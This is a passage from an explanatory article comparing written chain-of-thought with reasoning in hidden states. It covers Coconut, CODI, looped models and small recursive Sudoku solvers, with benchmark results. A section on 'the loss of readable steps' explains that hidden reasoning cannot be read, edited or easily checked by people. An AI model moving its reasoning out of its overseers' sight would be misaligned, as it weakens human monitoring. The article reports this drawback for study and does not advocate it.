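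Every model repeated its correct answers more often than its wrong ones on every set of problems. On a set of science olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its correct answers but only 22.3% of its wrong ones. Across all the comparisons, models repeated between 14% and 62% of their wrong answers. A model that had written three-quarters of a faulty solution could therefore still reach a different answer, though sometimes another wrong one. The text clearly had some influence, but much less than one would expect if every token irreversibly committed the model to a line of reasoning.

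### Models that cannot describe their own rules

A model can also follow a rule without being able to put it into words. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks in a single pass through the network, then asked them to explain what they were doing.

One task was a new game on a four-by-four board. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time and can capture the other only from "hot" squares, arranged like the dark squares of a chessboard. The models learned to play but invented incorrect rules when asked to describe the game, including one involving a hot square between the two pieces. The models also gave poor explanations for their moves in chess puzzles.

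In a simpler task, the models sorted numbers into increasing order. They could usually state that rule, but it is also the obvious guess, and such guesses can be misleading. In another task, which involved adding two numbers from a table, the trained models often described the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before any training.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train both models on the new board game, this time letting them reason in text before each move. Both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them. Because the training rewarded good moves rather than true explanations, a nonsensical explanation here is poor evidence of how the model chose its move.

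These results may not apply to larger models. The training was narrow, and even small changes to a task could make the models fail. In chess, the training also damaged their ability to explain anything, so their poor answers may not reveal much about self-knowledge in particular. Readers of the post suspected that newer models would do better, or that training could teach models to explain themselves. Still, the experiment shows that a model can apply a simple exact rule in its hidden states while describing a different one in its text.

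### When the hidden states matter more

Wang, who treats hidden states as the main place where models reason, also tested when the text matters more. He compared three ways of improving a model's answers with the same total computation. One changed the written reasoning, another changed the hidden states, and the third put the extra computation into repeated attempts or searching.

| Type of problem | What helped most | Lead over the next best, in points |
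|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Changing hidden states | 1.9 |
| Questions where the model had to follow a written search plan | Changing written reasoning | 2.3 |
| Harder mathematics that benefits from search | Adding computation | 3.4 |
| Writing code | No clear winner | 0.6 |

Wang also damaged the text and the hidden states separately. On grade-school mathematics, damaging the relevant hidden states while preserving the text lowered accuracy by 4.9 points more than doing the reverse. When the model had to follow a written plan, damaging the text lowered accuracy more, by 1.9 points.

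The leads are small, and none of the tests used Sudoku, chess or formal proofs. But like the other experiments, these tests show that the role of the text depends on the task. A model may already have most of the answer to a short problem in its hidden states, but on a long problem it needs somewhere to store intermediate results. In MAKER, the text certainly stored these results, because each request passed only the written position and the previous move to the next.

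This limits how many of a model's errors can be blamed on reasoning in words. Suppose a model's hidden states settle on the wrong digit for a Sudoku cell and the model then writes that digit down. The text records the mistake but doesn't cause it. If the model reads the digit back later, the text helps spread the mistake, but a hidden state could spread it too. Moving the reasoning out of words would remove only the errors that arise when a model puts a step into words or reads it back.

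## Language models trained to reason in hidden states

Several research groups have trained language models to carry out their intermediate steps in hidden states instead of words, which tests whether this makes reasoning more reliable. These models need fewer steps than models that write out their reasoning, but they have usually been less accurate at arithmetic. Their best-known success, on a set of logic puzzles, came mostly from how the researchers trained them.

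### Feeding the hidden state back in

Coconut, a method developed at Meta, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a token (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of hidden steps, a second marker switches it back, and the model writes the answer.

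A model trained only on text cannot use such inputs, so the researchers replaced the written steps in stages. Suppose the question is how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, at 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku. The table shows what comes between the question and the answer at each stage of training, with H for a hidden step.

| Stage | Between question and answer |
|---|---|
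| Start | 10 × 3 = 30; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | H H; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | H H H H; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | H H H H H H |

The training measures errors only in the remaining text, so the hidden steps need only help the model predict what comes next, not reproduce the equations they replace.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on three sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. In ProntoQA and ProsQA, the model must work out which made-up category something belongs to from a list of rules such as "every yumpus is a rempus". ProsQA has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. The researchers also ran two controls with the same staged training, one that replaced the hidden steps with filler tokens and one that left them out.

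| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, filler tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, no steps at all | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

A model using hidden steps scored almost 20 points higher than one using written steps on ProsQA, but about 9 points lower on arithmetic. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the need to search, because a model that writes its steps has to name a category before it can tell whether that path leads to the answer. In one puzzle, the model that wrote its steps reached a dead end and invented a rule to continue. Coconut, which used hidden steps, seemed to keep several paths under consideration. After one hidden step on the same puzzle, it gave its leading candidate a probability of 0.33,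 and after two it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

Arithmetic has fewer false trails but needs exact intermediate values, which fits the trade-off between exploration and precision that Zou and colleagues describe.

Most of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on the ProsQA logic puzzles appears to come from its staged training. A model with the same training but no intermediate steps of any kind scored 95.5%, so the training accounts for 18 of the 19.5 points between Coconut and written reasoning. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits models on these puzzles. On GSM8K, hidden steps scored 10 points higher than filler tokens but still lower than written equations.

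Coconut's advantage on logic also shrinks in a larger model. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the comparison on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, Coconut scored 97.6% on ProsQA and written reasoning 95.2%. On GSM8K, written reasoning led by 59.4% to 35.7%, although an earlier published score for Coconut with this model was 45.3%. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which applied a similar method to chess, argues that a model's trained parameters matter more than its use of hidden steps as a scratchpad.

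The arithmetic comparison provides little evidence about natural language, because the GSM8K training solutions contained only equations. The model that outperformed Coconut was therefore writing symbols one token at a time.

### Learning hidden steps from written ones

CODI, a later method, replaces the stages with a single round of training in which one model does two tasks. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, call these tasks teacher and student. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the working and the answer. In the student task, it takes six hidden steps and then answers. The training pushes the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". The quantity to minimise is

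L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_match

The first two terms measure errors in the text the model predicts for each task, and the third measures the gap between the two sets of hidden states, averaged across all layers. The Greek letters are the terms' weights.

Without the matching term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues removed the last line of the teacher's working because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that line, and its hidden state would contain little of the reasoning. Leaving the line in lowered the student's accuracy to 31.7%.

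The models were trained on two versions of the same problems, one with solutions written as equations and one that kept the explanations in words. This allows an unusually direct comparison of words and symbols.

| Model and training solutions | Immediate answer | Written steps | Hidden steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations only | 19.1% | 44.1% | 43.7% |
| GPT-2, with explanations | 19.1% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
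| Llama, equations only | 30.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama, with explanations | 30.9% | 54.1% | 49.7% |

Hidden steps were about as accurate as written ones with GPT-2, but 4 to 6 points less accurate with the larger Llama model. They were faster with both models, cutting GPT-2's time per problem by a factor of 2.7 compared with written equations and 5.9 compared with the longer written explanations.

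Explanations in words lowered the accuracy of written reasoning by 7.5 to 9.3 points, which supports the view that words are the wrong code, at least for small models doing arithmetic. But the explanations also lowered the accuracy of the hidden-state models by 5.9 to 8.4 points, and those models wrote no words before answering. Shen and colleagues think the extra words add noise and make the solutions harder to learn. If so, most of the harm happens during training, and a model trained on far more text might not be affected.

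CODI's hidden steps have no randomness, so running it again gives the same answer. Models that reason in writing can sample many solutions and choose the most common answer. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to give hidden reasoning the same flexibility. They train a model to sample hidden paths of varying length, making a path more likely if it leads to a good answer with little computation. They report higher accuracy than written reasoning, which is the strongest claim so far for hidden steps. However, their headline gain of 9.5% is an average improvement over other hidden-state methods, not over written reasoning.

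### Models that repeat their layers

Coconut and CODI both start from a model trained on ordinary text and need written solutions to train it further. A looped model can learn to use extra computation while learning to predict text.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers first convert the text into hidden states, e. The model then starts from a random state s₀ and applies a block of four layers, R, over and over:

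sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

Two more layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. The model has eight distinct layers, but with 32 loops a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Every loop receives e again, so information from the text remains available throughout. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, which trained the model to work with different amounts of computation.

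Huginn's scores on reasoning tests rose with more loops, up to the point where it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Extra loops kept improving scores for longer on word problems than on simple science questions. Geiping and colleagues hope such models can capture kinds of thought that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning, but they present looping as compatible with written reasoning.

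Huginn still needed written steps to do well, despite its looping. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that it scored 24.87% and 38.13% on two measures of GSM8K accuracy when it wrote its steps, and much lower when instructions suppressed them. The study found little evidence that the loops worked through the arithmetic step by step, though it could not rule this out.

Ouro, a pair of looped models, received far more training. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Training with eight loops was unstable, so they reduced the number to four. A small added component, called an exit gate, estimates after each loop whether another would help, so the model can use less computation on easy tokens.

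The table compares Ouro with ordinary models from the Qwen3 family. MATH500 contains harder mathematics than GSM8K, and BBH is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 78.9% | 82.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.9% | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 81.6% | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.1% | 62.3% | 77.7% |

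These results are impressive for small models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens of different material, and Ouro's last stage of training included many worked solutions. Four loops also take about four times as much computation per token as one, so the smaller Ouro model doesn't clearly use less computation than a model with 4 billion parameters.

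In controlled experiments, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts. This fits the mathematical results, since combining facts takes several dependent steps and storing them does not.

The researchers then trained Ouro on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to produce versions that write out their reasoning. On a 2024 competition for strong American school students, the larger version solved 64.7% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 61.3% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 73.0% for one with 8 billion. Ouro, a leading example of hidden-state reasoning, therefore still uses written steps as well as loops on its hardest problems.

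### Comparisons at equal size

Developers of the biggest language models do not publish their designs, so nobody outside the leading laboratories knows which hidden-state model of 2026 is the largest. It may be GPT-6 Astra, if the rumours that it loops its layers are true. The fairest tests of published designs compare a looped model with an ordinary one trained on the same data.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) did this with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. The looped model scored higher than an ordinary model on all 12 tests, by 14 points on GSM8K, 10 on a harder mathematics test and 22 on a reading test that requires some calculation. But it used more computation per token. Compared with an ordinary model that used the same computation to produce an answer, the looped model came close on reasoning and reading with 37% as many parameters, though it took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

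In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used the same amount of computation for the initial training of looped and ordinary models. The looped models, called Loopie, consistently did better at several sizes. They use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop makes answers take longer because it adds another full pass through the repeated layers. In standard software, the memory needed for attention also grows with the number of loops. *Closing the Loop* reports that its model generates text as fast as an ordinary model that uses equal computation, so looping mainly saves parameters.

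These are good results for looping, but they don't show that hidden steps are better than written ones, because the looped and ordinary models can both write out their steps. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) compared hidden and written steps in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same arithmetic problems with each method. On GSM8K, the model scored 55.4% with written steps, 47.2% with CODI and 36.7% with Coconut. Written reasoning used about 28 tokens per problem, while CODI and Coconut used eight positions.

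### What happens in the hidden steps

Three studies from 2026 examined the internals of Coconut and CODI models to see whether hidden-state models carry out the steps a person would write or find a shortcut.

Liang and Pan also tested whether CODI uses the running totals they had found in its hidden states. Starting from 6, for instance, the model might multiply by 9 and add 1 to get 55, keep the remainder of 5 as the middle total, then multiply by 3 and add 1 to get 16. The researchers took two problems with the same last multiplier but different middle totals, and copied a hidden state from the second problem into the first. Copying at the first hidden step changed the first problem's answer to the second's 80.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% at the fifth step. So in short calculations the early hidden steps carry the middle total, while the last multiplier passes directly from the question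 to the answer.

This breaks down in longer calculations, especially with prime divisors. Liang and Pan used a three-layer model to compare CODI with written steps on sequences of up to 32 tokens.

| Divisor | Immediate answer | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 5.3% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

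The low written score for 43 may reflect a failed training run, since written steps scored 100% with the prime 41 and 90.9% with 47. With 41, hidden steps barely beat an immediate answer. CODI did not track more of the totals even when allowed as many as 20 hidden steps. On this strictly rule-bound task, moving the steps into hidden states caused errors that writing them down had avoided.

The second study, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), replaced one hidden step at a time with zeros and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, while on commonsense questions the figure was mostly below 10%. Coconut was usually more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. The effect also depended on which step was replaced, and in several models the middle steps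 mattered most. A row of zeros is an unnatural input, so some answers may have changed because it disrupted the model, rather than because the model lost a particular result.

The researchers also traced how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In the hidden-state models, the influence often skipped over intermediate steps, and in Coconut it frequently went directly from an early step to the last. A chain of hidden steps is therefore not simply a compressed written solution. When stopped after a few steps, the models could already answer most of the commonsense questions that they could answer at all, but the number of arithmetic problems they could solve kept growing up to the sixth step.

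Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether people could recover the reasoning steps from the hidden states. They used each hidden state to predict a token and listed the ten most likely candidates. For the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the top candidates at three positions in a Coconut model were 30, 40 and 70, the results of the three equations. The candidates at other positions included the numbers used in those equations.

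When the models answered GSM8K problems correctly, researchers could find a complete valid solution in the hidden steps 65% to 93% of the time, if they could also use numbers from the question. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches were not chance. In a stricter test, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. With GPT-2 and Coconut, they could confirm a solution for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and for 93% when one check in three was enough.

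On arithmetic, these models seem to follow much the same steps as written reasoning, but less precisely. This may be because both methods learn from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning from the start, as looped models do.

### Keeping the numbers in text

If hidden steps are quick but imprecise, a model could write down only the results that need to be exact. Zhou, Su and colleagues built VITAL, a model that switches between hidden and written steps. At every position, a small added network determines whether the model writes a token or passes the hidden state on.

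To create training examples, they used a separate program to score how important each token in a written solution was. They kept the top 20% in each step and replaced each stretch of other tokens with one hidden step. One problem asks how much longer a car must drive at 80 miles per hour to cover 1,000 miles if it has already driven for 6 hours. The full solution and the mixed version look like this, with H for a hidden step:

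```
80 * 6 = 480    1000 - 480 = 520    520 / 80 = 6.5
H * 6 H         H - 480 H           H 6.5
```

When the researchers trained a Qwen3 model on solutions that included explanations in words, numbers made up a much larger share of its visible text than in full written reasoning, and function words and punctuation made up a smaller share.

Average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic problems was 65.4% when the researchers kept the most important tokens, 64.1% when they kept random ones, and 62.1% when they kept the least important, about the same as Coconut. Full written reasoning scored 71.3%. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers kept a larger share of the text. These results suggest that connecting words contribute little, but not that writing steps down does harm.

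The researchers also added random noise to the hidden states while a Llama model was reasoning. When they increased the noise, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut, as the theory of noise growth predicts. They did not run CODI in this test, so the result doesn't establish that mixed reasoning is more robust to noise than every fully hidden method.

VITAL's lead over other hidden-state methods is also uncertain. Zhou, Su and colleagues report that CODI scored 24.6% on GSM8K with GPT-2 and 37.1% with the smaller Llama model, but CODI's creators reported 43.7% and 55.6%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 56.0% when they trained the Llama version themselves. VITAL's best scores were 38.8% and 46.0%, so a well-trained CODI would have beaten it. Zhou, Su and colleagues' written-reasoning score for Llama was also lower than in the other two studies, which suggests that their training set-up was generally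 weak.

A later comparison with Qwen3 has a different problem, because VITAL had received reinforcement learning and the model that reasoned in writing had not. VITAL averaged 50.8% over four sets of mathematics and science questions, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning, and used less than a third as many steps. Without reinforcement learning, VITAL averaged 41.6%.

### The loss of readable steps

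When a model reasons in hidden states, people can no longer read how it reached its answer, a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. Zhou, Su and colleagues acknowledge this even for their mixed model, which shows only a few of its steps, and recommend safety checks before anyone uses it where mistakes are serious. Li, Bai and colleagues note that people can also no longer edit a step. Liang and Pan say it is difficult to verify whether a model has reasoned at all or has used a shortcut.

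The experiments with altered steps showed that written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that the intermediate results of Ouro's loops agree with its final outputs better than written reasoning does. But people need special tools to read those results, while they can read sentences and equations directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe written steps as an important signal of how far to trust an answer, despite their flaws.

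Decoding hidden steps can only partly replace reading written ones. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, decoding found valid steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points. A failure to find any valid steps could signal that the answer is wrong, but it would not show where the mistake was. This is a particular disadvantage on rule-bound tasks, because a program that checks written steps cannot check a hidden state until someone decodes it.

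## Small networks trained to solve one kind of puzzle

The most impressive results for reasoning without words come from networks far smaller than any chatbot. These networks cannot read or write sentences, and they learn one kind of puzzle from solved examples. The best of them solve nearly every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme, where language models still scored zero in April 2026. These results show that a system can solve very hard Sudokus without written reasoning, but not that written reasoning held the language models back, because the small networks had trained on the puzzles and the language models attempted them zero-shot.

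### Three solvers at work on one grid

The four-by-four Sudoku from earlier can show how three of these solvers work. Suppose a solver has filled in the puzzle on the left to give the draft on the right.

```
Puzzle         Draft
1 . | . 4      1 3 | 2 4
. 4 | . .      3 4 | 1 2
----+----      ----+----
. . | 4 3      2 1 | 4 3
4 . | . 1      4 3 | 2 1
```

The 3 and the 2 in the top row are swapped. The 3 clashes with two other 3s, one in its box and one in its column, and the 2 clashes with two other 2s in the same way. Everything else is correct.

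The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, improves a complete draft over and over. It keeps two sets of hidden states. One is the current answer, y, from which software can read a digit for every cell at any time. The other, z, serves as working notes. With x for the puzzle and f for a two-layer network, one round is

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

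Three rounds make a pass, and the model makes up to 16 passes, so it runs the same small network up to 336 times. With the draft above, the updates to z could record the four clashes, and the update to y could then swap the two digits. The network learns its updates during training, without anyone programming them. After every pass, the training software compares the answer with the correct solution and adjusts the network to bring the two closer.

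Chen, Gladstone and colleagues built the Energy-Based Reasoner, which follows the gradient of its energy function downhill. The number of clashing pairs of cells is a rough stand-in for the energy. The draft has four such pairs. Changing the 3 to a 2 leaves three, and then changing the original 2 to a 3 leaves none. The real energy is a score for hidden states, so each update can adjust the whole grid slightly instead of replacing one digit.

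The model stops once the gradient is close to zero, when small changes no longer lower the energy. The grid may still be wrong at that point, so the model can make several attempts at a puzzle and keep the one with the lowest energy, without needing an outside program to check them.

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, take a different approach and cross out possibilities. At the start, every blank cell could hold any digit. A small transformer, whose four layers run 16 times per step, estimates how likely each remaining digit is to be possible, and the software crosses out those below about 10%. If the first step removed only the digits already given in the same row, column or box, these candidates would remain:

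```
1   23 | 23   4
23  4  | 123  2
-------+-------
2   12 | 4    3
4   23 | 2    1
```

The grid is neither finished nor contradictory, so the software picks an unfinished cell at random and fills in the digit that the network rates highest. Suppose it puts a 3 in the second cell of the top row. The cell to the right can no longer be 3, and it can't be 2 because its box and column already contain a 2, so no digit is left for it. When the network detects a contradiction like this, the software abandons the attempt and starts again from the original puzzle. Several attempts run in parallel, and because they fill different cells, they are unlikely to all fail the same way.

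If the network crosses out a correct digit, that digit is lost for the rest of the attempt. During training, Davis and colleagues therefore penalised this mistake eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong digit.

The lattice model (a lattice is a mathematical structure, used here to order sets of candidates by how much they rule out) passes only the list of remaining candidates from one step to the next, not its hidden states. Text could also hold that list. The model does use hidden states within each step, but its accuracy counts against the idea that a solver must avoid turning its intermediate results into discrete symbols.

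### Scores on Sudoku-Extreme

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) came before all three and introduced Sudoku-Extreme in 2025. Its brain-inspired design has two transformer modules, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. HRM trained on 1,000 puzzles and about a thousand variants of each, made by changes such as relabelling the digits. The Tiny Recursive Model and the lattice model also trained on 1,000 puzzles.

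| Solver | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Energy-Based Reasoner, one attempt | 1.8 million | 99.4% |
| Energy-Based Reasoner, five attempts | 1.8 million | 99.9% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer | 0.8 million | 99.999% |

The scores rise as the networks get smaller, so these puzzles evidently do not need a large network. The lattice model gave only four wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations. In the rest, it either answered correctly or gave no answer.

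Pathway's reported score of 97.4% would place BDH between the Tiny Recursive Model and the Energy-Based Reasoner. Pathway attributes the figure to internal data and says BDH gave a single answer to each puzzle, without written reasoning or backtracking. In its announcement, Pathway does not give the model's size or the puzzles it was trained on. It describes the benchmark as having roughly 250,000 puzzles, but the public test set has 422,786.

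Pathway presents BDH as one architecture for both language and puzzles, which would be an advantage over networks that can only fill in grids, but the announcement gives no language scores for the model that solved the Sudokus. Pathway compared BDH with o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, all from early 2025, and took their scores of zero from the HRM paper. By October 2026, newer language models were solving between 44% and 68% of a sample of these puzzles, so the gap Pathway advertised in March has narrowed a great deal. Kona's 96.2% score also comes from its maker, and outsiders cannot yet compare either commercial system with the published solvers on equal terms.

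### Comparisons with language models on other puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so running it again cannot correct a wrong answer. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) add random noise to the model's hidden states and run it up to 100 times. They choose among the attempts using a component of the original network that had already learned to predict whether an answer was correct. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.3% to 98.75% without further training.

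Sghaier and colleagues then trained the model on five types of puzzle from Pencil Puzzle Bench, plus a sixth that they left out of the comparison because the original model already solved every test puzzle of that type. In Light Up, one of the five, the player places lamps to light every empty cell without any lamp shining on another. In Nurikabe, Heyawake and Tapa, the player shades cells, with different rules for each puzzle. The language models answered directly, without a program to check their moves.

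| Puzzle | Number tested | Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 15 | 97.8% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Light Up | 8 | 100% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Nurikabe | 9 | 88.9% | 44.4% | 0% |
| Heyawake | 7 | 85.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tapa | 10 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| All five | 49 | 91.2% | 34.7% | 24.5% |

Sghaier and colleagues found that only 55.1% of the puzzles were solved by any of seven language models, with or without a checker. They estimate that their own model costs about a tenth of a cent per puzzle, compared with $2.91 for Claude Opus 4.6.

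Sghaier and colleagues made almost 99,000 training examples for the small model by turning each training puzzle into ten versions, some partly solved. They point out that nobody outside the companies that built the language models knows whether those models had practised on similar puzzles. A general inability to follow rules in words would also not explain the large differences between puzzle types. Claude Opus solved seven of eight Light Up puzzles but none of 15 Sudokus.

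Sghaier and colleagues trained a second network that doesn't use words, a 27-million-parameter transformer, on the same puzzles. It had to answer in a single pass, and it solved one of the 49. Avoiding language and training on the right puzzles were not enough without repeated computation.

The language models in this comparison date from early 2026, and newer ones have probably closed much of the gap. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.6% on Pencil Puzzle Bench, but it almost certainly had help from a checker, so that score doesn't show which system would do better on these 49 puzzles without a checker.

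Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, reproduced HRM's 55% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, then tested it on 100 handmade puzzles from the publisher Nikoli, none of which appear in Sudoku-Extreme. HRM solved 98 of them. It needed fewer steps than on Sudoku-Extreme, which suggests that they were easier for it, but it can't have memorised their solutions.

Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between zero and four of the same puzzles. Almost all of these runs had a limit of 8,192 output tokens. The language models that later solved about half of their Sudoku-Extreme puzzles used 19,000 to 51,000 tokens on average, so the limit alone could have caused many of the failures. When Karasawa and Ichikawa removed the limit, Gemini solved two puzzles instead of none.

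### Failures inside the hidden states

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM, which solves puzzles without words, has several of the same problems as language models. This is evidence against the idea that words cause language models to break rules. Ren and Liu blanked out one row or a single cell in finished Sudokus. HRM sometimes reached the right answer and then changed it, and it stayed with the correct solution only about 75% of the time. In rarer cases, it never got a grid right even though only one digit was missing. Nothing in its design prevents it from overwriting the digits given in the puzzle.

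Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy grids to its training, which used only extremely hard puzzles and so gave it little practice at finishing an easy grid or leaving a solved one unchanged. When they added a simpler copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu also tracked HRM's answer to individual puzzles at each step. The number of mistakes usually dropped at first, stayed level for many steps, then suddenly fell to zero. In other cases, HRM settled on a wrong grid with few broken rules and never left it. They therefore described HRM as "guessing" rather than reasoning. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when they ran HRM on several altered versions of each puzzle, combined several saved versions of the network and kept the easier training puzzles.

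The Tiny Recursive Model gets stuck in a similar way. Sghaier and colleagues ran it 100 times with added noise on one puzzle it had failed, and 92 runs ended in the same wrong region of its hidden states. These networks hold a full draft and can change any cell at every step, which advocates say language models cannot do. They still get stuck on wrong answers, so writing tokens in order is not the only cause of this failure.

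"Guessing" may be too harsh a word for what HRM does. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the process as gradual refinement, because HRM's average accuracy improved steadily over 16 steps. Ren and Liu saw the same steady improvement in the average, but averaging over many puzzles hides sudden jumps that happen at different steps in different puzzles. Both teams agree that later steps help.

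Reading HRM's hidden states does little to settle what it is doing. Rodrigues and Kang could decode from them, with about 90% accuracy, whether a row or column broke a rule. But when they removed the parts that carried this information, performance changed about as much as when they removed random parts. A hidden state can contain information about the puzzle that the network doesn't rely on, much as a language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

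### Where the gains come from

The evidence suggests that HRM's performance comes from repetition rather than from its hierarchy of two processing speeds, which its creators emphasised. Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with transformers that had the same training data and about the same number of parameters. A transformer with no hierarchy that repeated all its layers 16 times did slightly better than HRM. A transformer that ran its layers only once got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong, as did an older type of recurrent network that moves along the row of cells once and doesn't revise its answer.

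The lattice model also depends on repetition. When Davis and colleagues ran its layers once per step instead of 16 times, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%. Four times as much training did not make up the difference.

In 2025, ARC Prize reached a similar conclusion about HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's analysis traced HRM's performance mainly to the outer loop that refines the answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) adds that follow-up work attributes a substantial part of the performance to correcting the network after every pass and to training on many variants of each puzzle.

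Jolicoeur-Martineau's own tests show how much the details of training matter. The table gives the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme with one thing changed at a time.

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Fewer repetitions in each pass | 73.7% |
| Attention in place of a simpler way of combining cells | 74.7% |
| Training that adjusts only the last update | 56.5% |

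The last version scores close to HRM's 55.0%, and HRM is trained in much the same way. Most of the improvement from HRM to the Tiny Recursive Model may therefore come from training the network on a whole round of updates instead of only the final update. Neither network uses words, so removing words cannot explain the improvement.

The role of the two sets of hidden states is less clear. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that merging them lowered accuracy to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues also merged them and found that accuracy fell because the network memorised its training puzzles, solving over 99% of them but no more than 57.4% of new ones. They fixed this by making some parts of the single state change slowly, like a running average, and reading the answer only from those parts. The resulting network beat the original Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points.

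HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model also cannot extend what they learn from nine-by-nine Sudoku grids to other sizes, according to *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026). A person who knows the rules can switch to a four-by-four grid at once. Freinschlag and colleagues used their own knowledge that the digits are interchangeable to design a network with that fact built in. After training only on nine-by-nine grids, it could attempt four-by-four, 16-by-16 and 25-by-25 puzzles.

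### How little Sudoku-Extreme requires

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) gives the strongest reason to interpret these scores cautiously. Its solver, CRAM, is the 1980s-style energy function that needed 42 milliseconds of training. For every pair of cells, a table assigns an energy to each combination of digits. The energy of a finished grid is essentially the sum of those values. Training lowers the energy of correct solutions and raises the energy of alternatives.

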